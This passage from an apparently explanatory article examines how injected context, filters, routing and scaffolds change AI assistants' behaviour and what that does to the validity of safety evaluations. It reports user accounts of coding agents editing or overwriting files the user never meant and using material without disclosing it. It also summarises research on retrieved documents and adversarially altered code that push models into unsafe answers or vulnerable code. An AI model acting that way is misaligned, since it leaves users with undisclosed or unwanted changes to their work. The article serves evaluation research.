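# How surrounding context changes an AI assistant's behaviour, and what that does to safety evaluations

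## What reaches the model, and what makes a test valid

An AI assistant is a program that answers people's requests with a large language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Most people reach the model through a host application, such as a chat website or a code editor, and the application sends the model more than the person typed. Developers and researchers run most safety tests, such as checking whether a model refuses to help with a crime, without a host application. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) object in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that the field treats the results as representative of products that add their own prompts and moderation.

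### One question, two inputs

Suppose a programmer asks a model, "How do I switch off the login check?" The first time, the programmer sends the question through the bare API, which gives direct programmatic access to the model with no system prompt, tools or other text from a product. Without their tools, the sample requests in Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contain only a model name, a limit on the length of the answer and one message from the user. In the programmer's request, that message is the eight-word question, and the model has no other information about the situation.

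The second time, the programmer types the same eight words into a code editor with a project open. Microsoft's editor VS Code assembles a prompt before it sends any request (VS Code, 2026). The prompt contains instructions on how to behave, the project's languages and frameworks, the open files, earlier turns of the conversation, tool results and memory from previous sessions. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* describes the user's question as only "one part of the full prompt". Users can check this in the editor's debug view, which lists each request with its system prompt, user prompt, attached context and tool calls. VS Code's *Debugging agent work* describes the contents as "the exact data that went to the model".

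The extra text matters because a language model computes its answer from its whole input. Developers train models to give different weight to instructions from different sources, but the model still processes the user's question together with everything else. The question about the login check could, if sent alone, come from someone locked out of their own website or from someone trying to get into another person's. An open folder containing the login page's source code makes the first more likely. Much smaller details may also matter. Microsoft (2026) warns developers of extensions for its editor that the operating system and even the directory path influence the model's decisions, including its choice of default settings.

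### The layers of a request

A full request has roughly five layers. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or host application places before the conversation. It can set a tone, forbid topics, describe the product or specify when the model should ask for permission. Users seldom see it. Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models, but Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, had to rely on a leak for the part that describes the tools.

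Tool definitions also reach the model as text, though they look like settings. A tool is a function that the model can ask a program to run, such as a web search or a terminal command, and its definition has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. When a request to Claude includes tools, the API writes a special system prompt. This starts with a statement that the model has a set of tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer wrote. A tester who supplies tools but leaves the system prompt blank is therefore still testing the model with a system prompt, not testing the bare API.

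Injected context is text that the host application adds to a request without the user typing it, such as the active file, the selected lines, a reminder, or a note from memory. Its position in the request varies. According to VS Code's *Debug chat interactions*, in one of the editor's older modes a user's custom instructions appear under the system prompt, while a saved prompt file appears under the user prompt. The layers describe where text comes from, but a model may have little evidence that the user did not write a given line.

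Then there is the conversation history. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the application has to send the earlier turns again each time, and it can shorten or summarise them as it does so. In an agent, an assistant that works through a task in many steps, this job falls to the scaffold: the program around the model that splits tasks, calls tools and passes text back (some sources say "harness"). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the arrangement as

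a_t ~ π( · | c(s_t) )

Here s_t is everything the agent has accumulated by step t, and c is the scaffold's rule for turning that into a prompt. The model, π, receives only the prompt c(s_t) and assigns a probability to each possible next action a_t. Two scaffolds with different rules can therefore lead the same model to take different actions at the same point in the same task.

The user's message usually comes last, and it is the only layer that most safety tests vary.

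### What acts outside the text

Two identical prompts can produce different answers, because parts of the system affect the answer without adding text to the prompt. Sampling settings are the simplest example. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program then draws one using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the program draws something other than the most likely option. Many models also have a setting for how long to reason before answering. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

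Filters are separate programs, often small classifiers, that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Those on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Injected context can therefore change the outcome by affecting either the model or the filter. For example, a file that happens to be open might set off the filter even when the user's question is harmless.

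What happens after a request is flagged depends on how it was sent. In Anthropic's own applications, a less capable model answers by default in place of the one the user chose, and a notice tells the user about the switch. On the API, this fallback is off until the developer configures it, and the flagged request returns a refusal, often with no text. A tester who sends the same borderline question about hacking both ways could therefore record a refusal from the API and a full answer from the application, though a different model wrote that answer. The response names the model that produced it, so a careful tester can catch the switch. However, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation and can send later turns straight to that model, without the marker that normally shows a handover.

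Routing, the choice of a model before any answer begins, can be harder to see. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a router in ChatGPT that sent individual emotional messages to a stricter model without notifying the user, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*. A user's price plan can also determine the model, though more openly, so "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" refers to at least two models. When GPT-6 came to all ChatGPT users in October 2026, paying customers got a model named Sol and users of the Free and Go plans got one named Luna, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*.

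The served system is everything that produces an answer: model weights, prompts, filters, settings, routing and scaffold. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* contrasts the model that a published safety evaluation covers with the system that people use, and adds hosting arrangements and continual updates to the things that can make the two differ.

### Three claims that one score can seem to support

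One test score may be used to support three claims that need quite different evidence. The first is about a model: "This model refuses to help write malware." The second is about one configuration: "This model, with this system prompt, these tools and these filters, refused 94 of 100 requests for malware." The third is about a product in use: "People who use this editor cannot easily get malware out of it."

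The configuration claim needs the least evidence, because a tester only has to run the configuration and count the results. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Singapore's government technology agency, recommends this approach for chatbots. The tester treats the whole application as a black box, sends it hostile prompts through a single entry point and scores the output. Zhang and colleagues think that a published agent score supports only this type of claim, since the model and the scaffold produced the score together.

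A claim about the model has to survive a change of surroundings, so the tester must change them. Hardy and colleagues put this into a formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models. In simplified notation,

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from some models doing better on some tasks, S is the variance from some models doing better in some scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term towards zero but does not change S/s. If S were as large as M, a test in one scaffold could not have a reliability above one half, however many tasks it included. A second scaffold would raise that limit to two thirds. The formula concerns rankings of models by the tasks they solve, but the same reasoning applies to safety scores. We can learn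 a lot about a model's behaviour in one setting from a large sample there, but not necessarily about its behaviour in other settings.

Claims about a product in use are the broadest, because they also cover the people using it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises most safety evaluations for leaving out the interface, how conversations unfold and who is asking. Tests of a chatbot's answers also can't detect some of the things that protect users. Goh and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a poor score may still be safe enough to release if, for example, users have to log in, and that a perfect score does not mean zero risk.

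### Validity and confounds

Evaluation validity is how far a test result supports the claim someone draws from it. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) summarises that field's professional standards, which attach validity to the interpretation and use of a score. On this view, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying which interpretation and use is meant. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies the same view to AI and adds that stronger claims need more evidence.

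*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes its categories of validity from earlier work by Salaudeen and colleagues. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the property it names. A quiz on safety rules, for example, may measure knowledge of the rules better than it measures conduct. Content validity concerns how fully a test covers its subject, and external validity concerns whether a finding carries over to other settings. Surrounding context threatens external validity most directly, because a bare API test samples a different setting from the product. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

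Comparisons bring a further hazard. A confound is something that differs between two compared conditions besides the thing under study and that could explain the result. Imagine a tester who sends 100 harmful requests to model A inside a code editor and the same 100 to model B on a chat website. A refuses 90 and B refuses 78, a gap of 12 percentage points (the unit for the difference between two percentages: 12% is two percentage points above 10%). Model A looks safer. But the tester has filled in only two of the four cells in this invented grid:

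| Share of harmful requests refused | In the code editor | On the chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% (measured) | 70% (not measured) |
| Model B | 94% (not measured) | 78% (measured) |

With these numbers, B refuses more than A in both applications, so the tester has ranked them in the wrong order. A's apparent lead comes entirely from the editor. Different numbers in the empty cells could make A the safer model, and the tester can't tell from the two measured cells which grid is correct. A comparison between models excludes an application's effect only when both models run in that application.

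In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several companies' models the same analytical task and prompts. They concede that their study cannot show whether the differences they saw came from training, product design, system prompts or ordinary variation between runs.

The usual way to control for the surroundings is to keep them the same for every model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, accept comparisons between models when the scaffold is fixed, and Zhang and colleagues would also accept a grid that varies both model and scaffold and reports the effect of each. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model in one plain scaffold and avoids commercial products, on the grounds that a score from inside a product reflects the product's engineering and that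 nobody can reproduce it after the next update. This removes the confound, but it means testing models in a scaffold that hardly anyone uses. Encarnación and colleagues instead left each route's system prompts and moderation as they were when they compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API. Any difference they measured therefore belongs to the route as a whole, and they can't tell which part of the route caused it.

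### Why the direction of the error is unknown

Products will probably make models safer in some ways, since a system prompt may contain safety rules and a filter may stop an answer the model would otherwise give. But testers could rely on a bare API score as a cautious estimate of a product's safety only if products never made models less safe.

The same layers can also have the opposite effect. A system prompt may tell the model to finish tasks without stopping to ask. A folder of source code may make an attack look like maintenance. A fallback model might be stricter or laxer than the model it replaces.

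Part of the problem is that many safety scores are refusal rates. If the programmer with the login question owns the website, the editor should answer, but a test that scores every refusal as safe would lower its score for answering. The same test would give the editor a higher score if a filter blocked innocent questions because of the files around them, even though this would protect no one.

Developers with full access to their own systems can wrongly predict the direction of the gap between how agents behave in safety tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the two at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, and they describe the direction of the gap as unexpected.

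Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. In a set of 100 requests, added context might lead the model to answer ten it would otherwise refuse and refuse ten it would otherwise answer, leaving the refusal rate unchanged. To detect these changes, a tester has to compare the responses to each request with and without the added context. The tester then needs a placebo context, neutral text of similar length and form, to find out whether the content of the added text caused the changes or only its length.

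## What code editors add, and what users have seen it do

Code editors are useful for studying injected context because they add a lot of it and their users notice when it causes problems. Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026) gives a harmless example. If someone asks a model in an empty chat which framework to use for a web app, it will probably recommend React, which dominates the training data. If the project already contains files for Svelte, a rival framework, the model recommends Svelte. The example is illustrative, and the article reports no counts. Most users would want the model to take those files into account, but problems arise when an editor adds a file unrelated to the request.

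### What an editor attaches

Many projects contain rules files, where a team writes standing instructions for the assistant, such as which tests to run. Zed, an open-source editor, has used a system prompt template with slots for the project's top-level folders, their full paths on the user's disk and the complete text of any rules file. It also told the model that project files are backed up automatically and that the user can always recover them, which was meant to stop the model from cluttering the disk with backup copies. But that statement might also make the model less careful about overwriting files than it would be in a test without it.

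Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes similar instructions from files named CLAUDE.md, which can be long. Anthropic's guide to the extension for Microsoft's editor, *Use Claude Code in VS Code*, includes a sample recommendation to trim a CLAUDE.md file that uses 49,000 tokens per request. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, so the file would be about as long as a short novel.

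The editor then adds what is on the user's screen. Claude Code attaches any code the user has selected to the message. It also attaches the file open in the editor, inside a tag that identifies it as an opened file, even when the user has selected nothing.

The text that reaches the model can depend on where in the editor the user types. If the user selects text in a file that git, a version-control program, is set to ignore, perhaps because it holds passwords, Claude Code's chat panel by default gives the model at most the file's path. This filter does not apply in the editor's built-in terminal, where the model can receive the text itself. The panel also removes invisible characters from whatever the user pastes or sends, so an attack that hides instructions in such characters might work over the bare API but fail when a user pastes the same text into the panel.

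It is also hard to predict what context VS Code's own chat will include. Whether the editor includes the active file or selection depends on the interface, the scaffold and the settings, according to *Work with chat messages and responses*. The page advises users to attach important files explicitly.

Cursor, an editor built on VS Code, also adds a list of open and recently viewed files, which can include files the user has already closed. The list gives each file's path and line count, with a note that the files may or may not be relevant to the conversation. Cursor also adds a git snapshot, taken at the start of the chat, that shows which files have changed and which of those changes the user has staged, or marked for the next saved version.

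### What Cursor's users reported

The fullest record of what these additions can do comes from a user, A_K2, in *Recently Viewed Files Injected into Chats*, a thread that began on Cursor's user forum in April 2026. A_K2 opened new chats to get a second opinion on plans and finished work from an agent that had not been involved. The agents in the new chats kept making the same mistakes as those in the earlier ones. A_K2 traced this to a file that they had all found in the recently viewed list and used.

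A tester who opens a new chat in an editor for each of 100 trials will probably treat the trials as independent, but each chat may start with the names of files from earlier trials.

Later posts in the thread describe agents working on the wrong file. In one, A_K2 had a plan open in the editor and asked a new chat to edit it. The agent began editing an unrelated README that A_K2 had closed. Asked why, it replied that the README was the only file on its list and that no other file was open. If that was accurate, the editor had wrongly given the agent the closed README and left out the open plan.

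In another case, A_K2 asked an agent to review the second version of a document, which was the only one open. The agent also used the first version in its review but didn't say so until A_K2 asked. It then explained that the first version was on the list and that using it had seemed a good idea. A Gemini model also reportedly overwrote a closed file because the file's name seemed to match the request, although the user wanted a new file.

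Another user had worked through about 65 problems with a website, using a spreadsheet from an audit tool. The user then ran a second audit, which found only six, and sent screenshots of those to a new chat. The agent found the old spreadsheet and started making changes based on it too.

The git snapshot caused a different kind of confusion. A user asked an agent to confirm which changes were staged. The agent gave a list, then added that its attempts to check with git had returned nothing, so it was relying on the snapshot attached to the session. The user had not attached one and did not know that Cursor had. The list may have been correct, but it came from a record made at the start of the chat rather than from the check the user had asked for.

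The clearest case is in a separate thread, *Agent receives unrelated "focused file / recently viewed" context without chat isolation*. The user's project had two folders, each for a different customer investigation. The conversation had been entirely about the first investigation when the user clicked on a file from the second, making it the focused file (the one in the active tab). The user then asked in Chinese what problems the customer had run into and which already had conclusions. The agent's answer included the second investigation, which the user had never mentioned.

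In *AI Assistant sees outdated files and attaches random files*, a user of JetBrains' assistant describes a problem similar to those reported in Cursor. The user attached two small files and asked for an explanation, and the assistant added unrelated files from a different project. This happened with Claude 4.6 Opus but had not happened with the default GPT model, so the same host application may affect some models more than others, though one user's impression can't establish that.

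### How much the reports prove

These are all users' accounts of their own work, and none of the users reports repeating a request without the list, so the agents might have made some of the same mistakes anyway. Coding agents can search a project on their own. An agent reviewing the second version of a document could easily find the first in the same folder, and an agent that can't tell which file the user means might well try the README.

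The two investigations are stronger evidence because nothing in the conversation gave the agent a reason to leave the first folder, and it answered wrongly while a file from the second folder was in focus. The user also listed the steps needed to reproduce the error, but didn't say how often they produce it.

Users often relied mainly on the agent's own explanation of the cause, which is weak evidence. When someone asks a model why it edited the README, it generates an answer from its input, which by then includes the list, the edit and the user's annoyed question. "The README was on my list" is a plausible answer whether or not the list influenced the edit. An agent's description of its prompt is more reliable than its account of its reasons, because it can copy the description directly from the prompt. Cursor's staff also confirmed that the list exists.

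The details are now hard to check because A_K2 had deleted the chat histories by the time staff asked for them. A_K2 could only narrow the model in the README case down to four candidates. People also rarely start a forum thread when an agent correctly guesses which file they meant, so we can't tell from the threads how often the list harms or helps.

Still, Cursor's staff accept the users' general explanation. Replying about the two investigations, they said the model is told the list may not be relevant but can still "over-weight the focused file and drift to the wrong case". They called this expected behaviour rather than a bug.

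Cursor staff say that the list contains only paths and line counts, not file contents. One user in A_K2's thread disputes this, because the agent described an old state of a file. Both could be right if the old contents came from somewhere else, such as an outdated search index. The difference hardly matters for most of the cases above, because a path alone can lead an agent to open the file and read it.

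### Why Cursor sends the list, and why a rule cannot stop it

Cursor includes the list on purpose. In the thread about the two investigations, staff said that without it the agent often loses track of what the user is looking at and "starts touching unrelated code". If so, the agent can end up in the wrong file with or without the list. It matters which happens more often, but staff gave no figures.

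An earlier bug gives their argument a little support. In *Cursor is having trouble finding open files*, a user had opened a single file instead of a whole project, and Cursor could not find it properly. Staff suggested opening the folder so that searches and edits would work on the current file. But the bug may have affected more than the agent's information about which file was open.

Many users would keep the list as the default and only want a way to turn it off, which they were already asking for before 2026. A user in *Is there a way to disable adding `Active Tab` to every chat?* liked to read the code while the agent worked, and each new message showed the agent which file the user had last opened. When the user read ahead in the plans for future work, the agent got confused about its current task.

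A later feature request, which cites A_K2's thread, proposes separate settings for recently viewed files and for open and focused files. Users could then keep the part that helps the agent follow along and turn off the part that carries old work into new chats. Staff had told A_K2 that no such setting existed and that more posts from affected users would make one easier to prioritise.

In the meantime, staff suggested keeping each investigation in its own window as a workaround, because the list covers only one window. They also suggested naming the relevant files in the message, closing unrelated tabs, or writing a rule that tells the agent to ignore open and recent files unless the user refers to them.

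The rule is the weakest of these because it can't stop Cursor from sending the list. The editor puts the user's rules into the system prompt, attaches the list to the first user message, and sends everything to the model together. No program reads the rule and removes the list before sending, so the model can only act on the rule once it has also received the file names. Staff at first told A_K2 that a rule would not help, but later in the same thread they recommended one. The two statements are compatible, since a rule may still reduce the list's effect.

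Such a rule may not reduce the effect much, since Cursor's own note about relevance already does roughly the same thing and did not keep the two investigations separate. A_K2 adds that when agents were asked at the end of a session whether they had followed the rules, they usually said no or only partly.

A rule that relies on the editor's list of open files can also fail if that list is incomplete. The user in *Restrict editing to files open in the IDE* wanted to know about every file the agent would change, so they wrote a rule allowing it to edit only open files. When the user had several files open and asked the agent to list them, it named only one, along with several recent files. An agent working from that list could edit a closed file while trying to follow the rule, or refuse to edit a file the user had deliberately opened. A test of whether the model obeys such a rule would not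 reveal this problem if the tester supplied a correct list.

### What users can see and switch off

Users' reports can only show what individuals happened to notice. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined the requests directly in *XOXO*, a paper mainly about attacks through small changes to a project's code. They carried out various coding tasks with seven assistants (GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine) and recorded the network traffic with a proxy, a program that sits between the editor and the model. These recordings are much better evidence of what a model receives than the model's own account.

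All seven assistants automatically sent material from the file the user was working on. All except Continue also drew on other files in the project, and Copilot and Cody drew on other projects too. Material from outside the current file came mainly from other open files and the chat history. The assistants also carried over exchanges from earlier sessions, and Štorek and colleagues warn that users may lose track of what is being reused.

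None of the seven let users view, limit or log the context it had gathered, or match that context to a particular request. Users could add files by hand, but could not use the same controls to exclude them. Štorek and colleagues attribute the missing controls mainly to limits on performance and storage. Those limits may matter for large amounts of code, but a list of file paths takes up almost no space.

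The finding about controls no longer holds for every product. VS Code users can now open a debug view and export a session's log to a file. They have to turn on logging beforehand, so anyone who notices odd behaviour while logging is off has to reproduce it to record it.

The input box in Claude Code's chat panel shows the name of the open file and the number of selected lines. Anthropic added a setting to keep the open file out of messages in version 2.1.271 and another for selected text in version 2.1.300. Messages still include both by default. Before the first setting existed, at least one user had written a script that changed the extension's code to remove the open file. Cursor's chat window does not show the list, and the staff replies of 2026 offer only workarounds.

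Claude Code users can also use a switch to repeat a request with and without the open file, to find out whether the added text caused a mistake. VS Code similarly recommends tracing a fault by changing one condition, repeating a comparable request, and confirming that both the log and the result have changed. The closest Cursor users can get is repeating the request in a new window, but that may also change which files are open and which one has focus, so it can't isolate the effect of the recently viewed files.

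## Experiments that vary the code and environment around a request

Researchers can keep the task fixed, change one thing around it and compare many answers, so they can get closer to the cause of such mistakes than Cursor's users could.

### One added sentence

Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) did this in *Safe by Accident* with a single sentence about a database. The sentence matters when a program crashes partway through a job. Suppose a shop's program refunds a customer by adding 50 to their credit and then marking the order as refunded. If the server restarts between the two steps, an operator will probably run the job again.

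The outcome depends on the database connection's mode. By default, sqlite3, a database library for Python, opens a transaction, which holds changes back until the program saves them together. The crash therefore discards the credit, and the second run refunds the customer once. In autocommit mode, the database saves each change immediately unless the code opens a transaction itself, so the credit survives the crash, the order still counts as paid, and the second run gives the customer another 50. Both modes are common, and code that opens its own transaction avoids the problem in either.

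Mahmud and colleagues had ten models write code for 24 everyday tasks, 19 of which used a database. One version of each prompt described only the task, and another added a note that the connection was in autocommit mode. The researchers then crashed each working program just before its writes and checked whether the crash left the data half-changed.

The note made little difference to the six coding models that ran on the researchers' own hardware. In autocommit mode, 78% of their working database code was unsafe without the note and 74% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. For the other four models, which the researchers reached through an API (Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5), the unsafe share fell from 54% to 25%.

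Having any note at all might have caused part of that fall, so Mahmud and colleagues wrote a placebo note in the same form that named the default mode instead of autocommit. For Gemma 4 and Flash-Lite, the placebo lowered the unsafe share by 5 to 6 points, and naming autocommit lowered it by a further 32 points. The placebo's small effect may come partly from reminding the model about connection modes. Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b did not receive the placebo, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the presence of a note. Naming autocommit cut the unsafe share of each by over 20 points, though, which is much more than the placebo did in the models that received it.

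The mode named in the note made no detectable difference for the six local models. An explicit request for crash safety cut their unsafe share from 78% to 52%, so they were able to write safer code but seem to have had trouble working out what the note implied. A tester who tried only these models might conclude that the note has no effect, which would be wrong for the other four models.

The environment in which the finished code ran also affected the results. Of the code that never left the database half-changed after a crash in the default mode, 54% failed in autocommit mode. Even for Sonnet 5, the best of the ten models, the figure was 26%. A tester who used only the default mode would have credited the models with protection that the library provided.

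### Different tools with the same abilities

A model's tools are part of its surroundings too. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave each of three models six sets of tools for fixing bugs. The sets offered similar abilities in different forms. In the simplest, the model typed commands into a terminal. Another added tools for searching, viewing and editing files, although the model could already do all three from the terminal. Each model attempted 65 tasks ten times with each set, making 11,700 attempts in all.

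The share of successful attempts stayed broadly similar across the sets, but consistency did not. Xu and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With ten attempts and k = 9, a task scores 1 if every attempt succeeds, 0.1 if nine do, and 0 otherwise.

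The separate file tools raised the average pass^9 of Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, from 0.020 to 0.094, which is the paper's headline 4.7-fold improvement. When the researchers ran 30 attempts per task instead of ten, the score rose from 0.027 to 0.087, closer to threefold. The stronger models gained much less, probably because the tools prevented mistakes that they rarely made. Kimi K2.5 went from 0.266 to 0.280 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.252 to 0.283. Qwen's malformed commands fell from about one per attempt to one per hundred attempts.

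The best set of tools also depended on the model. A tool that accepted plain-language searches raised Sonnet's pass^9 by 0.043 but lowered Kimi's by 0.031.

Xu and colleagues measured bug fixing, not safety, but consistency could matter just as much for refusals. A model might refuse 90% of harmful requests in each of two editors. In one, it might always answer the same ten requests out of 100, while in the other it answers every request one time in ten, so a user who keeps trying can get an answer to any of them. A test that sends each request once would give both editors about the same score.

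### Documents added to a harmful question

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tests how retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) affects models' answers to harmful requests. In RAG, an application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

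An and colleagues found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when the set was safe. Harmful information from Wikipedia therefore doesn't fully explain the unsafe answers. The model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, and it also drew on its own knowledge despite an instruction to use only the documents.

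Not every model became clearly less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe responses rose only from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones. Gemma-7B's rate fell slightly, but mainly because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions even when the documents contained the answer.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The instruction also changed along with the documents, which is a confound because telling a model to answer from the documents might itself make it more willing to answer. The "safe" sets may not all have been safe, because a paragraph that only one of the two AI judges flagged as unsafe stayed in the safe group.

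*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separates some of these possibilities by testing five small open models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer and least often when they were unrelated. Extra length alone therefore does not explain the unsafe answers.

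When given documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi became slightly less safe, and Qwen gave noticeably more unsafe answers. This supports An and colleagues' claim that harmless documents can lead to harmful answers, but in fewer models than they found.

Models often treated the unrelated documents as the material they were supposed to answer from, so the documents were not a neutral control. When Phi received a question about causing fatal car accidents along with articles on gardening, it replied that the articles didn't contain the information. Without the articles, it had refused because the request was harmful. If a test counted both replies as refusals, the gardening articles would appear to make the model safer.

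In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that an AI assistant's refusals in direct chat did not predict its refusals during longer work in a code editor.

### Context chosen to cause failures

In a code editor, other files in the project play much the same role as retrieved documents. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied next edit suggestions, which are changes that an editor proposes without being asked and that the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. To produce them, the editor sends the model recently viewed code, recent edits and related code from other files.

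The researchers built 410 test cases around twelve ways a suggestion might go wrong. They ran all 410 on Zeta, the open model behind Zed's suggestions, and tested a sample of 120 by hand in each of four editors: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed. Zeta's suggestions were insecure 74.44% of the time, and the average for the four editors was 77.92%.

Zeta's figure weights the twelve risks equally, although one of them accounts for 3,000 of the 4,100 trials. Weighting every trial equally would give about 55%. The researchers designed the test cases to trigger failures, and they describe their results as "conditional failure rates, not prevalence estimates for ordinary development".

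It is also unclear how many of the insecure suggestions the context caused. For most of the risks, Lyu and colleagues did not run the same case with clean context, so some of the suggestions might have appeared anyway. In one group of trials, the context contained no hint about which cryptographic method to use, and Zeta still chose an insecure one 90% of the time.

The cause is clearer when a suggestion contains something the model was very unlikely to guess. In 70% of one set of trials, Zeta's suggestion included a secret, such as an access key, from a configuration file that the programmer had only viewed. The four editors' suggestions did so in 31 of 40 trials. In a survey by the same researchers, 62.4% of 269 respondents said they had seen suggestions put data from a test environment, such as keys, into code meant for real use. This indicates that similar leaks happen in ordinary work,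 but it doesn't show how often they happen.

Štorek and colleagues, who recorded what seven coding assistants send, also tested much subtler differences. They altered code elsewhere in a project without changing what it does, then asked models to write something new. Across eight models, the altered context led to buggy code in an average of 83.67% of the tasks that a model had got right with the original context. In a separate set of security tasks, the models wrote code that worked but was vulnerable an average of 52.26% of the time. The models included GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which are now old. The researchers also demonstrated the problem in GitHub Copilot, and the case they reported no longer works.

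This is strong evidence of causation, because the change did not affect what the project did. In the Copilot case, the vulnerability appeared only with the altered code. But the percentages don't measure how often a programmer's ordinary edits have this effect, because the researchers searched for changes that would succeed. On the security tasks, the search took thousands of queries on average.

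An attacker can have a very high success rate even when the same problem is very rare in everyday use, because the attacker can search through many changes. Suppose that one harmless-looking change in 1,000 leads a model to write vulnerable code. A programmer who makes one such change has a 0.1% chance of causing the problem. Someone who tests 3,000 independent changes has a chance of 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, of finding at least one that causes it.

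### Ordinary project code

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring everyday context. They took 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. For each task, they removed a section of code and asked a model to write the missing code, without mentioning security. They then ran the project's tests and a known attack on the result. They kept the task and prompt fixed and varied only which other code from the project the model was shown. Eleven of the methods for selecting that code came from published research or existing coding tools and were designed to help produce working code rather than secure code.

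On average, these methods made little difference to security. When six models saw only the file they were editing, 12.6% of their attempts both worked and withstood the attack. The eleven methods changed that rate by −1.1 to +3.7 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A placebo, security-related code from an unrelated project, changed it by 0.3 points. The study was likely to detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more, so it can't rule out smaller effects.

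The effects on individual tasks can be much larger than the average. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write the part of an image library that reads a GIF's dimensions, where a width of zero could cause an error. Four of the methods supplied no code that checked for zero, and with these the attack succeeded in every run. Another method supplied the library's reader for a different image format, which had the check. GPT-5.4 reproduced the check, and the attack failed every time.

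Yu and colleagues confirmed the pattern by changing the context one piece at a time. Removing a safeguard lowered the share of secure code by up to 8.1 points. Adding one insecure example that already existed in the project raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points, while irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by 0.6 points. Real projects contain both safeguards and insecure code, so a code editor that adds more of a project to the prompt is likely to add some of each, and their effects can partly cancel out.

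With these controls, we can be fairly confident that the content of the added code, rather than its length, changed the security of what the models wrote. The single sentence about autocommit mode supports the same conclusion for Gemma 4 and Flash-Lite. We can be less sure how often this happens in an ordinary editor, because Yu and colleagues recreated the selection methods in their own test program, without the lists of recently viewed files, git snapshots and standing instructions that editors add. They also chose tasks where a human programmer had already made a security mistake, so the failure rates they measured are probably higher than those in routine programming.

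They measured the security of code, which may not respond to context as refusals do. None of these experiments removed one routine addition, such as the list of recently viewed files, from a real editor's requests and measured whether the model then refused more or fewer harmful requests.

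## Experiments that run one model inside different scaffolds

A scaffold controls how a task is divided and which parts reach the model, so it can change what the model receives without adding any files or documents. One experiment measured the effect on safety scores by giving six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* described the first results in early 2026. The October revision of the analysis is based on 60,112 scored answers and corrects several figures in the post.

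The author pre-registered the experiment, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to present a striking result afterwards as the one the study set out to test. It also leaves a record of failed predictions. The author had expected scaffolds to make no difference on one of the benchmarks, but that benchmark showed the largest drop.

### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

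The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's V3.2 and Mistral's Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026.

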